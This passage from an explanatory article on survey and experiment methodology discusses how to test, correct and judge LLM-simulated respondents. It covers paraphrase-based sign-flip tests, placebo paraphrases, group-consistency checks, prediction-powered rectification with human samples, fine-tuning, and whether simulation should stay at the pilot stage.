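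In the example, the average is at least 4 points from zero in only four combinations: the real one, the one with all plus signs, and those same two with every sign reversed. The p-value is 4 / 64 = 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. If the sixth difference had been +1, only two combinations would have qualified, and the p-value would have been 2 / 64 = 0.031. Using more personas makes each difference less noisy but doesn't add combinations.

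In the sneaker comparison, this test gave false alarms in at most 8% of samples for any model. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains that sign-flip tests of this kind need errors that are independent between groups and symmetric around zero. Independence is less plausible when the paraphrases are near-copies of one sentence. Symmetry could fail if one message has a few very odd paraphrases and the other has none.

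### Two errors in the published version

Helm and Priebe's formal model doesn't match their experiment. It works in log-odds and, as printed, gives paraphrase *j* of both messages the same phrasing shift:

- Message A: persona's leaning + *u*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ
- Message B: persona's leaning + *β* + *u*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *β* is the true difference between the messages, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is one persona's own reaction to the phrasing. Subtracting one line from the other removes everything except *β*. If this were right, phrasing could not create a false preference, and the sign test would have no reason to fail in the way the paper describes. The sneaker results show that it does fail. A version that fits them gives each sentence its own shifts:

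- Message A: persona's leaning + *u*ⱼ(A) + *ε*ᵢⱼ(A)
- Message B: persona's leaning + *β* + *u*ⱼ(B) + *ε*ᵢⱼ(B)

The difference now contains *u*ⱼ(A) − *u*ⱼ(B), which produces the 2*s*²/*M* term. The sign-flip test still works here if the shifts for both messages come from the same distribution, because swapping the two sentences in a pair then changes only the sign of the difference.

Under the printed model, using the same templates for both messages, such as "I'm looking for ___ to buy", could reduce noise, because the pair may share part of each phrasing shift, which would then cancel. If the paired shifts have correlation *r*, the phrasing term becomes 2*s*²(1 − *r*)/*M*. Helm and Priebe instead paired their sentences only by position in the two lists, so a different order could have given a different p-value.

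The paper's second error is its claim that, with enough personas, the test will detect any real effect even with a single paraphrase per message. The real combination and its mirror image always count toward the two-sided p-value, so with M paraphrases per message it can't be smaller than 2/2ᴹ. That minimum is 1 with one paraphrase and 2/32 = 0.0625 with five, so the test needs at least six (2/64 = 0.031) to reach 0.05, however large the effect is. Even with six, extra personas don't guarantee detection, because they don't remove the phrasing term.

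The paper nevertheless reports that, with five paraphrases, the test found a difference in up to 67% of samples. Counting every combination of sign flips could not produce that result. Helm and Priebe instead draw combinations at random, and with few draws the estimated p-value can fall by chance below the lowest value an exact count allows. With 20 or fewer pairs, a computer can list every combination in seconds, which avoids the problem.

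When the paraphrases have no natural pairs, researchers can use a different permutation test that shuffles the labels A and B across all of them. Ten paraphrases can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252 = 0.008, and five paraphrases per message are enough to give a significant result.

### Spend on paraphrases before repeats

Helm and Priebe also compared sneakers with boots, using 25 paraphrases for boots. The table shows how often the sign-flip test found a difference with 50 personas. Both columns use the same number of answers:

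| Model | 5 paraphrases, 20 runs each | 20 paraphrases, 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 29% | 90% |

The first column should be zero under an exact test, so its precise values mean little. The advice to add paraphrases before repeat runs still holds, because it follows from the variance formula. Raising the number of paraphrases from 5 to 20 cuts the phrasing term to a quarter, while extra runs reduce only the noise. In Helm and Priebe's simulations, using most of the budget for paraphrases was also nearly always better than adding personas.

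A significant result means that the model's preference persists when the messages are reworded, but people may not share it. In the estimates, Mistral 8B prefers sneakers and Qwen 3 8B prefers boots, though the test seldom detected Qwen's preference. Testing more paraphrases of the same messages can't show which model is closer to real shoppers.

### Paraphrases as a placebo

Many experiments change one detail of a scenario, such as a patient's gender. A researcher can also paraphrase the scenario without changing its meaning, then check whether changing the detail alters more answers than the paraphrase does. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

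The placebo rewording should change about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a patient description, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed its advice in 14% of cases. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore make the edit look harmless.

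Yang and colleagues used placebos of matching length to re-examine an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for one model's reaction to more colorful language. The usual comparison with repeated runs was much easier to pass. It showed an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase placebo.

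These results don't rule out a gender effect. The re-examination used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make a gender effect harder to detect against the placebo. Counting changed answers can also miss a small shift in one direction. When Qwen3 32B was asked to guess whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the person's gender changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average.

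### Checking whether simulated groups add up

A cheaper check looks for answers that can't all be true of one population. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate, on a six-point scale, how much a claim could harm specific groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person. If men average 2 and women average 4, the population average can't be 5. For some share *q* of men, it has to satisfy

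average = *q* × men's average + (1 − *q*) × women's average

Neumann and colleagues turned this into two tests of logical consistency and added a third test based on expectations:

| Test | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|
| Weak consistency | The average person's rating falls between the men's and women's ratings on a chosen share of claims, such as 80%. |
| Strong consistency | A single value of *q* fits all the claims on a topic. |
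| Expectations | Men and women agree on trivial claims such as "A circle is round" and differ on abortion claims. |

Suppose that on a second claim men give an average rating of 3, women 5 and the average person 4.8. The average person's rating lies between those of the two groups, so it passes the weak test, but it implies that only 10% of the population are men. If the average person's rating on the first claim was 3, it implied that 50% are men, so no single population fits both ratings.

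The researchers applied the consistency tests to four divisive topics, with four wordings of the request for an average opinion. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording, 12 passed the weak test at the 80% level and only two at 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test. GPT-4.1 passed only on illegal immigration, with one of the four wordings. None of the nine models met both parts of the expectations test. An early GPT-3.5 version gave men and women different ratings even for the trivial claims, while GPT-4 showed almost no gap between them on abortion.

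A failure of the weak test can be trivial when the groups' averages are close. If men average 4.00 and women 4.07, an overall average of 4.10 fails, but it is only 0.03 outside the range, which hardly matters. A pass can also be uninformative. One version of Amazon's Titan model passed the strong test on claims about Black Americans with any share of men from 0% to 100%, so its answers didn't indicate any particular population.

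Training GPT-3.5 further on human ratings of 40 claims made it pass every test of common-sense expectations, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%, so researchers need both kinds of test. These tests require no new human data, but they can't show that the model's ratings match people's. To check this, Neumann and colleagues collected about 1,600 human ratings and found that all six newer models understated the gender gap on abortion.

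### Reading the reasoning for misread questions

Statistics can show that a wording shifts answers, but not why. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, look for the reason in the text a model produces before it answers. Their system gives a draft questionnaire to 50 varied personas, and a second model searches the personas' reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently.

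One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-made content online in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI reasoned that it couldn't recognize such content and chose "not sure". Another chose "often" because it was good at spotting AI content. Both judged their own skill rather than how much AI content they had seen. The suggested revision asks about content that people *believed* AI had created.

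Hazra and colleagues compared the system with six paid human testers and with a language model that criticized the questionnaire without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The averages were 2.44 for the system, 2.31 for the model alone and 1.53 for the human testers. The first two scores didn't differ significantly, but the system found 49 important problems that the model alone missed, and missed 11 that the model alone found. Some of that advantage may come from a newer model, since the system used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms and the model alone was Opus 4.6.

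In a separate test, 12 researchers tried the system on their own studies. It flagged a question in one researcher's Ethiopian survey that asked people without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had already found similar problems during fieldwork. Another researcher complained that the simulated Indians resembled a 1980s stereotype but still considered the criticisms accurate. Hazra and colleagues argue that the personas don't need to be realistic, because a question with several incompatible readings is defective whoever comes up with them. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer, so a suspected misreading is a reason to check the question but doesn't prove that people will misread it.

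The same method could explain an odd paraphrase in a sign-flip test, such as the sixth pair in the library example. It is best to read a few personas' reasoning before the main run, so that the results can't influence the choice of sentences.

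## How can human answers correct the error that remains?

A result that stays the same under every paraphrase can still be wrong about people, but a small sample of real answers can correct it. The usual method is rectification, also called prediction-powered inference. The researcher averages the simulated answers, then adds the average difference (human minus simulated) from a sample that has both kinds of answers.

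### The estimator

Suppose a pollster simulates 10,000 residents and 70% of them oppose closing the library on Sundays. The pollster also surveys 200 real residents, of whom 55% oppose it, and runs a persona for each of those 200. Of these personas, 68% oppose the plan, so the model is 13 points too high on the people it can be checked against. Taking 13 points off the large simulation gives

0.70 + (0.55 − 0.68) = 0.57

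In general, with *y* for a person's answer and *ŷ* for the model's answer as that person,

Corrected estimate = average of *ŷ* over *N* simulated people + average of (*y* − *ŷ*) over *n* real people

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain why this works even with a biased model. On average, the first term equals the model's mean and the second equals the human mean minus the model's mean, so the model's mean cancels. Any single sample can still be off by chance, as in an ordinary survey. The size of that chance error depends on the variance:

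Variance = Var(*ŷ*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *ŷ*)/*n*

The first term is tiny because simulated answers are cheap and *N* can be large. The second is smaller than in an ordinary survey if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. Let Var(*y*) be 0.25, Var(*ŷ*) 0.21 and Var(*y* − *ŷ*) 0.22:

| Method | Variance | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 0.25/200 = 0.00125 | ±6.9 points |
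| 200 people and 10,000 simulated | 0.21/10,000 + 0.22/200 = 0.00112 | ±6.6 points |

A survey without the model would need 0.25/0.00112, or about 223 people, to be this precise. Adding the 10,000 simulated residents therefore improves precision about as much as surveying 23 more real residents would.

### What a bad prompt costs

Suppose the prompt is so leading that the model always answers "oppose". The corrected estimate is then 1.00 + (0.55 − 1.00) = 0.55, the same as the survey result, so the pollster gains nothing from the simulation but isn't misled by it.

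A prompt that makes the model's answers erratic does more damage. If it raises Var(*y* − *ŷ*) to 0.30, the corrected estimate is only as precise as a survey of 164 people, so the pollster would have done better to ignore the model. Bad wording makes the corrected estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average.

To limit that loss, researchers can multiply every *ŷ* by a weight between 0, which ignores the model, and 1, which gives the plain correction above. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.56. Using that weight changes the estimate to 0.56 and makes it as precise as a survey of about 274 people, compared with 223 for the plain correction.

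These corrections require the human sample to be a random draw from the same population as the personas, or to be weighted to match it. If library users are more likely to answer the survey, the correction shifts the estimate for the whole population toward their views. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, simulated surveys in which people's answers affected whether they responded. Even with a more elaborate correction, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time.

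The correction also requires the researcher to finalize the prompt and the model before seeing the human answers it uses. Otherwise, a chance match between model and human answers, like the one in Cummins's first study, can make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and rectification compared

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three US survey questions. One, from a national health survey, measured how many calories people ate in a day. The other two came from Pew. One asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

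Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, produced answers in four ways. Two methods only changed the prompt, and two fine-tuned the model on human answers. The researchers then applied the correction with 100 human answers per question:

| Source of the simulated answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, plain correction | Error, weighted correction | Sample-size gain, plain | Sample-size gain, weighted |
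|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | −32% | 3% to 6% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −36% | 1% to 14% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey's earlier data | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | −37% | 1% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning on other polling questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | −43% | 1% to 2% |

(Errors are percentages of the true value, averaged over the three questions. The plain gains are averages and the weighted gains are ranges across questions.)

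Little of the large fall in error came from the model. The average weights were about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 people. A simple average of those people's answers would also be right on average, but the comparison doesn't report the error of that simple average. The last column shows the gain from using the model, which was usually a few percent.

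The plain correction made the estimates less precise than the human sample alone, which probably explains its larger remaining errors. It helps only when the differences between human and model answers vary less than the human answers do, or Var(*y* − *ŷ*) < Var(*y*). If the model's answers vary as much as people's, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The digital twins described earlier averaged only 0.20.

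The correction can also make a subgroup's estimate worse. Suppose a model is 10 points too high for men and exactly right for women. An overall correction takes 5 points off both, leaving men 5 points too high and women 5 points too low. On the calorie question, Krsteski and colleagues found that an overall correction reduced the error in six of seven subgroups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. To report on a subgroup, a researcher needs enough human answers from that subgroup to correct its estimate separately.

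Human answers used for fine-tuning can't be reused for the correction. With 1,000 human answers to the calorie question, the error was lowest when 200 were used for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest average gain in precision, but that gain was very uncertain. The researchers recommend using most of the answers for the correction.

### Why the gains are small

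With plenty of simulated answers and the best weight on them, adding them to answers from *n* people gives an estimate about as precise as one from *n*/(1 − *r*²) people alone, where *r* is the correlation between the model's answers and theirs. A correlation of 0.2 therefore adds 4% to the effective sample size, and one of 0.5 adds 33%.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's authors, writes in a blog post about it, *Validating language models as study participants*, that the gains in existing demonstrations are "only up to about 15%". By the formula, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of 0.36.

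That figure summarizes results so far, and better models should raise it. But people are hard to predict, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Suchecki and Florès's 31 attributes predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers. A model that matched their regression's accuracy would add only 1/(1 − 0.19) − 1, or about 23%.

Conventional machine learning models can outperform language models in this method. Wei and Zhu tested both on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census-type records instead of invented personas. Conventional models trained on earlier survey data increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12% on average, and by over 30% for a few health questions. Language models increased it by less than 3%, but they can answer a new question immediately. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as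 a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 human answers.

A pollster with many questions may gain more by choosing how many people answer each one. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. Their rule assigns more people to questions with more variance left after the correction, so a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many people. They used past surveys to predict that variance from each question's wording. The weighted correction alone cut the average squared error by 3.6% and 1.5% in the two datasets, and adding the allocation rule brought the total reduction to 11.4% and 10.5%.

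### A framing effect needs people under both wordings

Applying a correction measured under one wording to both wordings leaves the estimated framing effect unchanged. Suppose the pollster also tests a second wording of the library question, and 85% of the simulated residents oppose the plan under it, compared with 70% under the first. The uncorrected framing effect is 15 points. Subtracting the same 13-point correction from both figures gives 72% and 57%, which still differ by 15 points.

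To correct it, the pollster has to put the second wording to another 200 people. Suppose 60% of them oppose the plan, compared with 84% of their personas:

| | Simulated, *N* = 10,000 | People, *n* = 200 | Their personas | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 70% | 55% | 68% | 57% |
| Wording 2 | 85% | 60% | 84% | 61% |
| Difference | 15 points | 5 points | 16 points | 4 points |

The model exaggerated the effect almost fourfold. The estimate of the corrected effect is also imprecise, because the variances of the two corrected figures add. If the second wording is as noisy as the first, the margin of error is about 9 points, and the pollster can't tell whether the wording has any effect on people.

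In real data too, errors under one condition can be a poor guide to errors under another. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries took part in a control group or one of 11 exercises meant to change their climate views. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku matched individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the exercises' effects were twice as large as the regressions' errors.

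Li and Ji also chose a prompt by how well the model's answers matched those of people in the control group, which is all a researcher can do before running the experiment. Choosing the prompt this way made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of the effect on climate-friendly action, the average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

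Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) reach the same conclusion mathematically in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. Sharing a correction between related tasks introduces bias whenever the model's errors differ between them. Data from other tasks can still add precision if they reveal a curved relationship between the model's answers and people's. Using these data only to shift or rescale the model's answers gains nothing in large samples, because the weighted correction is already as precise. Each task also has to keep its own human answers for the final correction.

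A company can test a new wording without asking anyone, but this requires a stronger assumption. It can use past experiments to learn how the model's answers relate to human ones, then apply that relationship to the new wording. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* shows that this works if similar people would respond the same way to any two wordings that get the same answer from the model, and if the relationship still holds for the new wording.

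The paper applies the method to 417 headline experiments by the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Question headlines lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's uncorrected predictions gave 39% of that effect, and the two most flexible corrections gave 62% and 68%. The remaining difference could be due to chance, which is all the paper's conclusion that these corrections close the gap means. In a separate computer simulation, a relationship learned from two old treatments put the effect of a new one at 0.58, when it was actually 0.72.

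### Fine-tuning on human answers

Unlike rectification, which corrects only the estimate, fine-tuning changes the simulated answers. This matters to researchers who want to ask simulated people follow-up questions. In Gui and Toubia's pricing study, fine-tuning reduced the error far more than rewording the prompt did.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments and used them to fine-tune two open models. On experiments left out of training, the better model's response distributions were 26% closer to the human ones than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included other conditions of the same experiment, the improvement on unseen conditions was 71%. Researchers who fine-tune a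 model on human answers to some versions of a scenario can therefore expect better predictions for the rest.

These percentages measure how well the distributions match within each condition, and Li and Ji found that this match is only weakly related to accuracy about effects. Fine-tuned models can also lack variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that a version of Tulu 3 70B trained on World Values Survey answers showed no variation on one question where people differed substantially. GPT-4o, without that training, also showed none, so fine-tuning may have failed to restore variety rather than removed it. Either way, a fine-tuned model still needs correcting, as the 34.7% error in Krsteski and colleagues' comparison shows.

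### The right direction and the wrong size

A simulation can agree with an experiment on whether an effect exists and still be useless for estimating its size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. The labels raised people's ratings slightly, and all three models reproduced the direction of this effect.

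The next table gives the size of the effect as partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels explain once the other measured factors are set aside. The last column is the difference between ratings of headlines that favor the rater's own political side and those that favor the other side:

| | Effect of labels (partial η²) | Own side minus other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 points |
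| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | About 0 |

Measured by partial η², the labels' effect was 56 times as large for Llama as for people. Some of that gap may come from the measure, which compares an effect with unexplained variation. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes random variation. If Llama's ratings varied less than people's, the same shift in rating points would produce a larger partial η². Comparing the shifts in rating points would settle this.

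GPT-5.2, the newest and largest of the three models, did well on both measures, which made it the most human-like. But a researcher without the human data wouldn't have known which model's results to trust. The study also used only one prompt. Hoq and Weninger recommend using simulations to screen hypotheses and human data to estimate the size of effects.

### Should simulation stop at the pilot stage?

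Screening hypotheses is exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. Confirmatory research tests a specific hypothesis, and readers expect its error rates to be known. *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that evidence of a good match between simulated and human results in earlier studies can justify simulation only for exploration. One reason is that a model's errors may be related to what is being studied. The paper cites a case in which a model labeled data with 90% accuracy, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

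The case for limiting simulation to pilots is that mistakes do little harm there. If a model wrongly suggests that a message will persuade people, the human study that follows will show the error. Pilots with a few dozen people are also unreliable, and a simulation can try hundreds of versions of a message before the human study.

However, a model is a poor filter if it produces effects whether or not they exist. The same paper describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are real effects. At those rates, a model would flag about 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90, so only about one flagged idea in ten would be real, the same share as before screening. This calculation is pessimistic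 because both rates are the highest across the models and a nonsignificant human result doesn't prove that an effect is absent. Ranking ideas by predicted size may work better than counting significant results, because predicted and real effects often correlate even when the predictions are too large.

A pilot with a model also can't reveal the effects that the model misses. If a wording affects people but not the model, the researcher drops the idea and never runs the human study that would have exposed the error. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by including in the human study a few ideas that showed no effect in the pilot.

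Rectification lets simulated answers contribute to a confirmatory result without determining it, which is the main argument against a strict limit. A 12% gain on a survey of 1,000 people is equivalent to adding 120 respondents, who would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices Tewari mentions. That may justify the extra work for a large or repeated survey. In a small study, the human answers needed to measure the model's error may already be enough to answer the question. If the choice is between a small human study and none, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* calculates that the human study is more valuable when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the treatment is unlike earlier ones. But companies would most like to rely on simulation for new treatments.

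Hullman suggests a way to use language models in planning a study, even if they don't predict people correctly. A researcher can ask a model to invent data in which an effect is large, small or limited to one group, then check whether the planned sample and analysis would detect it.
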